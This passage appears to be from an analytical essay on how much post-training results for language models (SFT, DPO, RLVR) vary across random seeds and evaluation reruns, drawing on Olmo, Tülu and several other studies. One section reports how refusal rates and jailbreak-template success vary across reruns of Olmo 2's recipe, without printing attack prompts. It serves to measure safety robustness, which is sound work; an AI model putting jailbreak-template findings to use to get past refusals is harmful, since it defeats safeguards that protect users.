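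Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute more of the variation to hardware. They ran the same models on five computer clusters, and average AIME scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each average covered ten seeds, their default, sampling alone would typically produce a gap of 3 to 6 points between the highest and lowest of the five averages, so the effect of hardware is probably smaller than the 8 and 6 points observed.

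Prompt format and decoding settings change a model's average score. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved some models' scores by as much as 15 points. Models trained to follow instructions did worse without their chat template, the standard formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. A low limit on answer length reduced scores by cutting off reasoning before it reached an answer. Taking more samples doesn't remove these effects, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the score under the chosen settings.

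According to the announcement of Ai2's *olmo eval*, papers often used different prompts and task formats for the same benchmark, which made many claims about the best model impossible to reproduce. Standard errors rarely account for every source of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small.

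A tester can use identical settings for two chat checkpoints, such as DPO and RLVR, and most of the shift those settings cause should cancel in the comparison. A base model and its SFT checkpoint are harder to compare fairly because the SFT checkpoint expects a chat template, while some base models do better without one. Part of the measured difference may reflect how well the prompt suits each model, whichever prompt the tester chooses.

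### Olmo 3's measurement

Ettinger and colleagues measured evaluation noise for their whole test suite. They evaluated 14 models three times each, including their own final models and competitors, calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores, and averaged those figures over the models. (They call the results variances, but by their own description they are standard deviations.)

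| Benchmark | What it tests | Answers per question | Average standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | expert-level science | 1 | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | chat, judged by a language model | 1 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | checkable instructions | 1 | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 1 | 0.56 |
| OMEGA | mathematics | 1 | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 32 | 0.54 |
| HumanEvalPlus | programming | 10 | 0.46 |
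| AGI Eval | standardized exams | 1 | 0.43 |
| BigBenchHard | mixed reasoning | 1 | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 10 | 0.29 |
| MBPPPlus | programming | 10 | 0.27 |
| MATH | mathematics | 1 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | knowledge of many subjects | 1 | 0.22 |
| PopQA | factual recall | 1 | 0.16 |

Ettinger and colleagues classify the first three benchmarks as high-variance and AIME as stable, but AIME is stable only because each evaluation averages 32 answers per problem. With one answer per problem, its standard deviation would be about 0.54 × √32 = 3.1 points, twice that of GPQA. MMLU is stable without this averaging because it has about 14,000 questions.

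A stable score can still be a poor measure of ability. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 71.6 on AIME 2024 after RLVR, and the binomial standard error for 30 problems at that score is 8.2 points. If the standard error from sampling is 3.1 points with one answer per problem, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 7.6, since the variances add. Retesting on the same 30 problems would probably give a score within a point or so of 71.6, but 30 new problems of the same kind could easily give one in the low 60s.

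The figures in the table are probably all a little low. The standard deviation of three values underestimates the true one by about 11% on average, even with the usual correction for small samples. If the GPQA figure is low by that much, the true one is about 1.67.

### GPQA and IFEval across the stages of Olmo 3 7B Think

The scores for Olmo 3 7B Think are each "the mean of three runs", and here "runs" means evaluations of one checkpoint. GPQA goes from 45.8 after SFT to 48.6 after DPO and 46.2 after RLVR. IFEval goes from 77.9 to 75.9 to 88.2. If *s* is the standard deviation of a single evaluation, the difference between two such means has a standard error of

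$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{3}+\frac{s^2}{3}}\approx 0.82\,s$$

Using the averages for the 14 models gives 1.21 points for GPQA and 0.72 for IFEval.

| Benchmark | Stages compared | Difference | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | SFT to DPO | +2.8 | 2.3 |
| GPQA | DPO to RLVR | −2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPQA | SFT to RLVR | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| IFEval | SFT to DPO | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| IFEval | DPO to RLVR | +12.3 | 17 |
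| IFEval | SFT to RLVR | +10.3 | 14 |

Both GPQA changes between neighbouring stages just pass 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. But both depend on the same DPO score, so they aren't independent evidence that DPO improves scientific reasoning and RLVR then damages it. If the three evaluations behind that score happened to come out high, chance would produce both a rise and a fall.

The standard errors are also uncertain, because the 14-model averages may not match these particular checkpoints. If the standard deviation for GPQA is 1.67, the two ratios fall to 2.1 and 1.8. For a model that scores near 47% on 448 questions, the standard deviation could be as high as 2.4, which would make the rise after DPO only 1.5 standard errors. The evidence that the GPQA score changed between the stages is therefore weak.

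The 12.3-point rise in IFEval is clearly real. The 95% interval for the difference between the two checkpoints is about 10.9 to 13.7 points on these prompts. Including variation from the choice of prompts and ignoring the benefit of pairing raises the standard error to only about 2.3 points for a test of roughly 500 prompts. The 2.0-point fall after DPO is probably also real on these prompts, but it might not hold on others.

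Anyone who needs a more precise comparison on GPQA can download the checkpoints and test them again, without any training. Evaluating each checkpoint thirty times would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.4 points.

More testing won't reduce the training deviation, though. The interval of 10.9 to 13.7 would be the same whether reruns of RLVR from this DPO checkpoint all scored close to 88 on IFEval or ranged from 80 to 92.

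## How far SFT and DPO results move between reruns

In 2024, Ai2 measured training variance for one stage of Tülu 3, SFT, by running the recipe with five random seeds at 8B and three at 70B. It averaged each model's scores over its benchmark suite.

| Seed | Tülu 3 8B SFT, average score | Tülu 3 70B SFT, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
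| 789 | 59.8 | not run |
| 1011 | 59.8 | not run |

The 8B averages span 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The 70B averages span 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The 70B standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval is about 0.7 to 8.4. The 8B interval, 0.08 to 0.37, lies entirely below that, so the 70B model seems to vary more. Ai2 released the best run at each size, so the published SFT checkpoints come from the top of these ranges.

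Ai2 doesn't appear to have published an equivalent table for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues ran their repeated tests on finished checkpoints, so those tests measure evaluation variance. The closest public counterpart for another Ai2 model comes from researchers outside Ai2 who reran the post-training of Olmo 2 1B, a small model from the previous generation. Their results are below, with the other DPO studies.

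### What an average over benchmarks hides

Suppose each of *m* benchmarks has a training standard deviation of *s*, and the deviations on any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average is then

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

Tülu 3's development suite has about twelve benchmarks. If their deviations are uncorrelated, the average varies 0.29 times as much as a single score. The 8B figure of 0.13 for the average would then correspond to about 0.45 points on a typical benchmark, and the 70B figure of 1.3 to about 4.6. If all the scores rise and fall together, a single benchmark varies no more than the average.

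The movement may also be uneven across benchmarks. A 3.6-point shift on one benchmark, with no change on the other eleven, would produce the whole 8B range, and larger shifts in opposite directions could partly cancel out. The seed table therefore can't show whether the 8B model's IFEval score of 72.8 after SFT is typical of its recipe.

*CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, reports two runs each of SimPO and KTO, two preference-training methods related to DPO, on a 9-billion-parameter model. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57.0% and 55.0% on questions involving four events. The KTO runs scored 35.0% and 41.5% on those questions, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. Their overall scores differed by only 2.5 points, and both runs scored 14.5% on six-event questions.

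### The Greek study's collapsed run

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the study of Greek reasoning models, found a much larger spread than Tülu 3's. It fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, three times with different seeds. Each run used LoRA for one epoch on 59,107 Greek problems with written-out reasoning. The test had 1,000 questions on mathematics, commonsense and logic, and the models always output the most probable token, so sampling added no noise.

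| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Share of reasoning in Greek | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy across reruns has a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every accuracy effect that the researchers had attributed to better data or a different training schedule was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions. In a later check, they predicted that training on 15,607 examples chosen for well-structured reasoning would beat training on the same number chosen at random by more than 2 points. The chosen examples gave 69.5 and the random ones 69.0. Training on the full pool, which was four times as large, also gave 69.5.

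Almost all of the bad run's drop in average score came from logic, where it scored 20.6 points below seed 42. If the three subjects count equally, that gap accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost on the average. The three runs differed little on mathematics and commonsense, averaging 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6 across the two subjects.

Each logic problem asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The logic score is the average of three recalls, where recall is the share of a class's problems that the model answers correctly. In one model, changing the seed cut recall on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% and left the other two classes roughly where they were. With recall of about 15% on false statements and 69% on unknown ones, the logic scores would be

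$$\frac{84.7+15+69}{3}\approx 56, \qquad \frac{17.3+15+69}{3}\approx 34$$

These are close to the scores for seeds 42 and 43. The model had started answering "unknown" where it used to answer "true". The paper attributes this to a changed default answer rather than a lost ability to reason. That is plausible, since even the better run got only about one in seven false statements right. Some of the shift may also come from scoring. When an answer lacks the requested final line, the scorer searches the rest of the text for something that looks like an answer, and it did this for 41% of the bad run's answers.

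A standard deviation describes these results badly because two runs are 0.2 points apart, the third is about 7.6 points lower, and none is near the mean of 73.8. If training deviations were small and symmetric, a released checkpoint would score slightly above the recipe mean about as often as slightly below it. If runs occasionally collapse, most checkpoints score a little above the mean and a few score far below it. The main unknown is then how often a run collapses, and one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation is also wide, at 2.3 to 27.7 points, and it assumes a normal distribution, which a collapse would violate.

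The failed BERT runs in Dodge and colleagues' experiments also formed a separate group. Such failures are easier to notice than jitter. A tester who saw one reasoning model omit the requested answer line 41% of the time would have reason to suspect a problem with that training run without doing a second one.

The language of the reasoning didn't change with the seed. Before fine-tuning, the model reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 problems, and afterwards all three runs did so on almost every problem. A share this close to its maximum has little room to vary, as the paper acknowledges, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. It stayed between 132 and 152 words across the seeds, compared with a median of 1,010 for the original model. A single checkpoint pair would have been enough to detect both changes. The rate of another behaviour, leaving out the answer line, ranged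 from 3% to 41%, so these results don't show that behaviour in general is more stable than accuracy.

One accuracy effect did survive, based on fifteen training runs. Six models trained only on reasoning data averaged 73.6, and nine that had further training on a mix including ordinary conversation averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings between the groups, and a permutation test gave *p* = 0.0008. But the version of the training data also varied within both groups. Comparing only models trained on the same version raised *p* to 0.125, though so few comparisons remained that *p* could not have been below 0.06.

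### SFT studies with small spreads

Most other SFT studies with several seeds report spreads closer to Tülu 3 8B's. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to use software tools, with five seeds each. Their mean accuracies were 61.1%, 63.2% and 66.0%, with standard deviations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of how to arrange teams of AI agents, reports a standard deviation of only 0.10 points across three SFT runs, but this is again for an average over benchmarks. That average fell from 83.0 to 82.3 during SFT, while scores on grade-school math and programming rose considerably.

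In the trivia study by Fu and colleagues, accuracy on the same test varied far more between runs with one recipe than with another. Three runs of ordinary SFT with LoRA had accuracies between 0.520 and 0.522, while the four runs of the study's own first two stages, described earlier, had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

Even a small spread between reruns can be larger than the effect being measured. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on four amounts of data. With one seed, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. The researchers then trained three new models at each size. The average error rate at each size was between 3.97% and 4.07%, with no improvement from more data, and the original 2,600-example model was the best of the sixteen trained.

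### Gains from DPO across seeds

For a published SFT and DPO pair, the most useful quantity is how much the gain from DPO varies when both stages are rerun. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured this with five seeds in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained a model to reconstruct a text from a single internal activation of another model. SFT taught it to reproduce the text, and DPO then favoured reconstructions that kept the names, numbers and other information needed to answer questions about the text. For each seed, they subtracted the SFT model's score from the score of the DPO model trained from it.

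DPO raised the score on questions about a text's main point by an average of 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across the five pairs. For questions about details, the average gain was 7.0 points and the standard deviation 0.9. If the gains are roughly normal, another rerun would probably improve the main-point score by between 6 and 12 points. A single pair would therefore show the right direction and the approximate size of the gain. This is a favourable case, though, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the rewards used to choose DPO's preferred responses, so training directly optimised for the score.

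Other DPO results vary by similar amounts. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, for both ordinary DPO and its own variant. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the three SFT runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and so did the three DPO runs. KTO varied more, scoring 48.9, 51.3 and 53.2. Its best run beat every DPO run by more than 3 points and its worst scored below two of the three DPO runs, so comparing one run of each could have ranked the methods either way.

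### Reseeding SFT, DPO and GRPO on survey opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, reseeded whole sequences of stages on three base models, including OLMo 2 7B. They trained each model to answer survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. Eleven versions of the training data contained from 0% to 100% Democratic answers, in steps of 10%. The agreement score measures which side the trained model takes:

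$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_D}{n_D+n_R}$$

Here *n_D* and *n_R* are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the majority Democratic or Republican answer. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train every model with three seeds. The seed set the data order, the initial adapter weights and the sampling in GRPO. Each later stage started from the checkpoint with the same seed, so the spread includes differences carried over from earlier stages.

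The table shows the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, in percentage points. Each figure is a root mean square over the eleven data mixtures, so it is steadier than a standard deviation from only three runs.

| Stages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
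| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

On all three models, results varied less between reruns after SFT followed by DPO than after SFT alone. The spread would have grown if DPO had fully preserved the variation from SFT and added independent variation. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed in their experiments.

The comparison doesn't quite follow the same checkpoints before and after DPO. The SFT row covers models trained on all eleven mixtures, but every DPO run started from an SFT model trained on the balanced mixture, and those models may have varied less to begin with. DPO also didn't reduce the spread everywhere. DPO after GRPO produced the largest spread in the table for Llama and OLMo 2 and the smallest for Qwen3.

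These spreads are small compared with the effect of the data. The eleven Llama SFT models had agreement scores from 0 to 99%, depending on the mixture. The study's main finding, that the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, held in all three seeds. A single run per mixture would have been enough to show that pattern, but not to establish a difference of 3 or 4 points between two training methods.

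### Refusals in a rerun of Olmo 2's post-training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a rerun of Ai2's recipe by outside researchers, is the closest of these studies to a published checkpoint pair. It used Ai2's own code, commands and data for Olmo 2 1B, with about 866,000 SFT examples and 378,000 DPO pairs. Training updated all the weights without dropout, so the seed set only the order of the examples. The researchers ran DPO from one SFT checkpoint with three seeds and measured how often each model refused the prompts in seven safety tests. Each model generated 20 responses per prompt, so sampling noise should be small.

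| Test | Refusal rate with three DPO seeds (%) | Range, in points | Change when repeating the first seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | 37.3, 29.7, 30.9 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 52.9, 46.6, 48.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench human jailbreaks | 55.6, 49.9, 50.9 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.6, 67.4, 70.1 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| XSTest | 40.5, 38.2, 37.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench behaviors | 64.6, 61.6, 62.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
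| StrongREJECT | 91.2, 88.3, 89.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The first seed, which Ai2 also used, gave the highest refusal rate on all seven tests, so averaging across them does little to reduce the variation between seeds. The three models' mean refusal rates are 59.1%, 54.5% and 55.7%. This is the correlated case in the formula above, probably because a model's general tendency to refuse affects its results on every test. The tests overlap in what they measure far more than Tülu 3's twelve benchmarks do.

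Repeating the first seed changed no rate by more than 1.6 points. GPU rounding, which the seed doesn't control, therefore seems to matter less here than the order of the data, although one repeat isn't enough to confirm that.

The same experiment also shows DPO enlarging a difference that SFT scores barely revealed. The researchers' SFT model and Ai2's had refusal rates within 0.8 points of each other on every test. After DPO with the same seed, the two resulting models differed by 4.2 points on WildJailbreak and 3.3 on the HarmBench jailbreaks. A researcher who compared only the SFT scores would have thought the two starting checkpoints interchangeable. (To get this close to Ai2's models at all, the team first had to discover that the released SFT checkpoint did not start from the base weights its model card names.)

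The relative success of different jailbreaks varies much less between reruns than the refusal rate does. The main part of the study applied the same post-training to many other 1-billion-parameter base models, using two seeds for each. Between two models that differed only in the post-training seed, the success rates of individual jailbreak prompts had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. When one attack template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's on the first model, the order reversed on the second only 2.2% of the time. A uniform rise or fall in refusals does not affect a correlation, so the high correlation is consistent with the large movements in the table.

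Which of the 91 templates was most successful was a less reliable finding. The top template stayed the same after a new post-training seed in only 67% of pairs, since a small change can reorder several templates with nearly equal success rates.

### Which explanations the evidence tests

The choice of metric is the best-tested explanation for the range of results. Several studies measured the same trained models in different ways, so any difference in spread can't come from the amount of data or the training method. In the Greek study, the same three models differed by about 20 points in logic and by 2 in the other subjects combined.

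*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) makes a similar comparison for length-normalized DPO, the version that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use. Over six fresh seeds, accuracy changed by an average of −0.2 points on an extraction task, −3.3 on a JSON task and −32.5 on a routing task. The standard deviations, calculated from the study's intervals, are 2.4, 1.2 and 7.2 points. Routing accuracy fell sharply with every seed, so a single run would have detected the drop, but its estimate of the size could easily have been off by 10 points.

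The large movements in the Greek and Olmo 2 studies involve answering "unknown" instead of "true", refusing a borderline request and omitting the final line, each a single tendency that affects many questions. A slight change in such a tendency can flip many answers the same way. On a test of many unrelated facts or calculations, small changes in the weights help on some questions and hurt on others, so most of the effect cancels. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies was designed to test it.

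There is weaker evidence that answer format affects the spread between reruns. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with three seeds and tested each model with several answer formats. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 points for direct answers and 1.5 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Longer answers give small differences more chances to change the outcome, but with only three runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in eight even if the true spreads were equal.

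Researchers have suspected at least since the BERT experiments that results vary more between reruns when there is less training data. Dodge and colleagues found the largest seed effects on the smallest datasets, but those datasets were also different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Tülu 3 8B is consistent with the idea. Its results had a range of 0.3 points with nearly a million prompts, compared with 7.7 points in the Greek study, which used 59,107 examples. Olmo 2 does not fit it well, since its refusal rates moved by up to 7.6 points despite a large preference dataset. None of the studies discussed here reran one recipe at several data sizes, so this explanation remains untested for current models.

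LoRA alone does not explain the differences in spread either. Its random starting weights add a source of variation, and the Greek study used it, but Fu and colleagues also used it in their ordinary SFT runs, which agreed to within 0.2 points. Results in the Olmo 2 rerun moved a lot without it. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model with both LoRA and full training and found the same overall pattern. They used no extra seeds, so their comparison shows how LoRA affects the average result but not the spread.

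Model size may also affect how far results move between reruns. Tülu 3's table suggests this, but its 70B recipe also used a lower learning rate and a different number of runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* suggests that DPO becomes less stable with scale, because two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K. These are only two runs, and both scored far below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 49%, so more than size probably changed between the experiments. The Greek model routes each token to a few of its 256 expert subnetworks, and the paper leaves open whether that routing amplifies the effect of the seed.

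## How far RLVR results move between reruns

The few published reruns mostly don't show RLVR test accuracy varying more than SFT or DPO accuracy, even though RLVR has more sources of randomness because the model writes the answers it learns from. The standard deviation across seeds is typically about one point, close to the smaller SFT and DPO spreads. There is less evidence on behaviour that isn't directly rewarded, but some of it suggests larger differences between reruns.

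### How a small early difference can grow

In the earlier example, GRPO samples eight answers to a problem that the checkpoint solves 10% of the time. Two runs start from that checkpoint, and run A gets one correct answer while run B gets none.

1. GRPO credits run A's correct answer with 0.875 and each wrong one with −0.125. In run B, every answer gets exactly zero.
2. The update makes run A's correct answer, and others like it, more likely. Run B learns nothing from the problem.
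3. The updated models write the next answers. If run A now solves such problems 12% of the time, its next group has a 64% chance of containing a correct answer, compared with 57% for run B.

Run A is now also more likely to learn from the next problem of this type, so its lead tends to grow. It doesn't grow forever. If the success rate is *p*, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability

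$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

This is 57% when *p* is 10% or 90%, and 99% when *p* is 50%. Once run A solves most of these problems, many of its groups are entirely correct and provide no training signal, which gives run B time to catch up.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, a study of models that use tools, derive the same pattern from an idealized version of RLVR without sampling noise. In their analysis, accuracy on a question changes over training time *t* as

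$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)$$

If two runs start at 5% and 10%, this equation takes them to 28% and 45% at *t* = 2, and to 89% and 94% at *t* = 5. The gap grows from 5 points to 17, then shrinks to 6. Real training is messier, but the equation suggests that reruns should differ most when training stops in the middle of a steep climb.

The runs converge here because the reward pushes accuracy up in both of them. Nothing similar happens to a habit that earns no reward of its own. Let *u* be the share of answers in which the model uses a tool. Hu and colleagues show that, in the same idealized setting,

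$$\frac{du}{dt}=u(1-u)\,(p_{\text{tool}}-p_{\text{no tool}})$$

The last two terms are the model's accuracy with and without a tool. Tool use increases if it is associated with more correct answers and disappears if it is associated with fewer.

If tool use makes no difference to accuracy, the right-hand side is zero and *u* changes only by chance. Suppose the model uses a tool half the time and a group contains four correct answers. Only 37.5% of such groups will have two correct answers with the tool and two without. In the rest, one style usually gets more credit and becomes more common in the next batch, and nothing pulls the share back to half. Two runs can therefore end up with different rates of tool use but the same accuracy.

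### What holds runs together

Large batches reduce the effect of chance in any one group of answers. Hu and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 512 questions for every update, or 2,560 answers. GRPO also clips its objective, which limits how much one update can gain by making a well-rewarded answer more likely. In the GUI study by Li Chen and colleagues, the limit was a 20% increase in likelihood.

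The starting checkpoint also matters, because it determines which improvements are easy to make. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports an extreme case in which Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained 24.6 points on MATH-500 when rewarded for correct answers, 21.2 when rewarded only for incorrect answers, and 15.8 when rewarded at random. Other open models, including OLMo 2 7B, did not respond this way. Much of the gain seems to have come from something the Qwen checkpoint could already do. If so, reruns from that checkpoint would all tend to improve, whichever answers they sampled.

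A reward that every run can raise has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues' main experiment shows how selective that effect is. They used SFT to teach three copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to zoom into images and run Python code, each from a set of demonstrations with a different number of tool calls. They then gave all three the same GRPO training, rewarding only correct final answers.

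| Tool calls per tool-using demonstration | Accuracy before and after GRPO (%) | Questions with tool use before and after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3 → 67.7 | 67.7 → 75.0 |
| Two or three | 47.4 → 67.7 | 58.5 → 20.8 |
| Four or more | 43.5 → 66.2 | 50.6 → 5.4 |

GRPO narrowed the range in accuracy across the models from 16 points to 1.4 but widened the range in tool use from 17 points to 70. The models started from different checkpoints, so they differ far more than reruns of one recipe would. But a tester who looked only at accuracy would have thought they were nearly identical.

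Olmo 3 shows a milder version of this. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B Think SFT checkpoint with RLVR twice, once on instruction-following data alone and once on mixed data. Both rewards targeted IFEval, and the two versions scored similarly on it, but only the version trained on mixed data kept a high score on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark.

### Accuracy across seeds

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs. The researchers trained 7B and 32B models to solve programming contest problems, rewarding a program if it passed the tests. The seed experiment used three rewards that differed in which tests counted. The loosest used only tests with short inputs, so a slow program could pass, and the strictest used all the tests. They ran each reward with three seeds at each model size, for 18 runs, and all runs of the same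 size started from the same SFT checkpoint. The table gives means and standard deviations for the 32B model after 6,000 steps.

| Outcome (%) | Short-input tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hard problems: program too slow or used too much memory | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 3.3 |

(One caption describes the solved problems as hard ones only, but the failure rates rule that out.) At 7B, the standard deviation of the share solved was between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to the seed, but Tülu 3's SFT runs at 8B and 70B seemed to show the opposite.

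Only the rate of wrong answers under the strict reward varied much between reruns. Sampling during evaluation can't easily explain its spread of 3.3 points. With ten answers to each of roughly 120 hard problems, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, and a spread of 3.3 would occur in about one in 200 sets of three runs. The share of slow programs varied by only 0.9 points, so the changes in wrong answers must have been offset by changes in either solved problems or responses with no readable program. The latter is more likely because the overall score was steady. The reward is zero for wrong answers, slow programs and responses with no readable program, so it does little to stop runs from failing in different ways.

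Even so, one run per reward would have been enough to show the effect of the tests. Moving from loose to strict tests cut the share of slow programs by 8.6 points and raised the share of wrong answers by 11.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for slow programs and 3.4 points for wrong answers.

Li Chen and colleagues' replication gives a cleaner view of training variance because their evaluation adds no noise. They tested one checkpoint three times on different GPUs, and each time it got 278 of 510 answers right on OSWorld-G, a test of desktop tasks. In contrast, the scores of fixed checkpoints varied by several points when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested public RL models with sampled answers. Across Li Chen and colleagues' three training seeds, the highest and lowest accuracy differed by 0.4 points on OSWorld-G (about 2 answers),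 0.6 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with professional software (about 9 answers), and 0.9 on held-out examples from the training source (about 18 answers). The differences were this small even though the runs trained mostly on different prompts.

The paper concludes that, on every benchmark, this spread is smaller than the gap between the best model and any model that skipped GRPO or started it from a late checkpoint. That is true on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro, but not on the held-out examples, where the best model and one of the models trained without GRPO both scored 76.5. The conclusion also doesn't cover the other models that started GRPO early. One of them scored only 0.6 points below the best model on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is no more than the range across seeds.

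Harder tasks and smaller tests give larger spreads. Liu, Sun and Tan (2026), in *DAGent*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions by searching for evidence, with three seeds for each of several methods. Their three tests had 150, 103 and 100 tasks, and the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 3.0 points, or roughly one to four tasks. The best method raised scores by 9.6, 6.8 and 5.7 points over the untrained agent, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5, so a single run would almost certainly have shown an improvement. The simplest agent gained an average of 2.9 points on the 103-task test, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If those runs follow a normal distribution, about one in six would show no gain.

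Liu, Sun and Tan also tested versions of their method with parts removed, running each version once. Without one component, the scores were 1.6, 1.0 and 0.7 points lower. They accept that the smaller of these differences lie within seed noise, but take the consistent direction as support. This is weaker support than it looks, because all three scores come from the same trained checkpoint, and one slightly unlucky run could lower them all.

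*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to each run's progress. The researchers ran one recipe three times and used the variation among the fitted curves as the margin for judging whether a change to the recipe had any effect. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours also closely predicted progress up to 16,000, including in the repeated runs, so the general course of a run is fairly predictable, at least for a stable recipe.

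The survey-opinion experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues are the main exception to these modest spreads. After SFT and GRPO, agreement scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on two of the three base models. Many of the datasets mixed Democratic and Republican answers, so the reward may not have pushed every run firmly towards the same party's answers.

### Two starting checkpoints with different spreads

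Training variance can also depend on the checkpoint RLVR starts from. Hu and colleagues compared two SFT datasets for their tool-using model. The full set had 2,000 demonstrations, three-quarters of them with at least four tool calls. The filtered set kept 320 demonstrations, chosen mainly for long reasoning before each call, and repeated them so that both models trained on about the same number of tokens. Each model then received 32 GRPO updates. The researchers repeated the comparison with three seeds and tested every final checkpoint on 6,431 questions.

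| SFT data | Accuracy in main run | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 66.24 | 67.47 | 1.08 |
| Filtered set | 69.75 | 69.58 | 0.19 |
| Difference | 3.51 | 2.11 | |

The filtered-set model outscored the full-set model with every seed, so the main run ranked them correctly. But the gap in the main run was two-thirds larger than the average gap, almost entirely because the full-set model scored unusually low in that run. The mean and standard deviation imply that it scored about 67.9 and 68.3 in its other two runs. Roughly half of its shortfall in the main run came from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts that makes up less than a sixth of the questions. The full-set model's CharXiv score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across seeds.

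The filtered data may have made GRPO more repeatable, but with three runs each, standard deviations this far apart would occur about one time in 17 even if the true spreads were equal. A plausible mechanism is that reruns should differ most when accuracy climbs steeply, and the full-set model started at 43.5% accuracy with tools available and had to climb 23 points in 32 updates. Hu and colleagues didn't test this. It is also unclear from their description whether each seed repeated SFT as well as GRPO. If so, part of the spread would come from SFT.

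The spread across RLVR reruns from one starting checkpoint may not apply to a published pair that starts from another, even with the same RL data, reward and settings. For example, reruns from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint wouldn't necessarily show how much results vary when RLVR starts from its DPO checkpoint.

### The OLMo 2 team's several seeds and Olmo 3's second run

Developers' own accounts make RLVR sound less dependable. On the day Ai2 released OLMo 2 in November 2024, a member of the team wrote that the need for multiple seeds in RL was an important lesson (Interconnects, *OLMo 2 and building effective teams for training language models*). With SFT or DPO, a developer can get good results mostly by varying settings such as the learning rate, but with RL "you often need multiple seeds for each run." The night before the release, the team had about half of its eventual gain from RLVR. By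 morning, running more seeds for longer had added a few points. The final gain for the 13B model was over 4 points.

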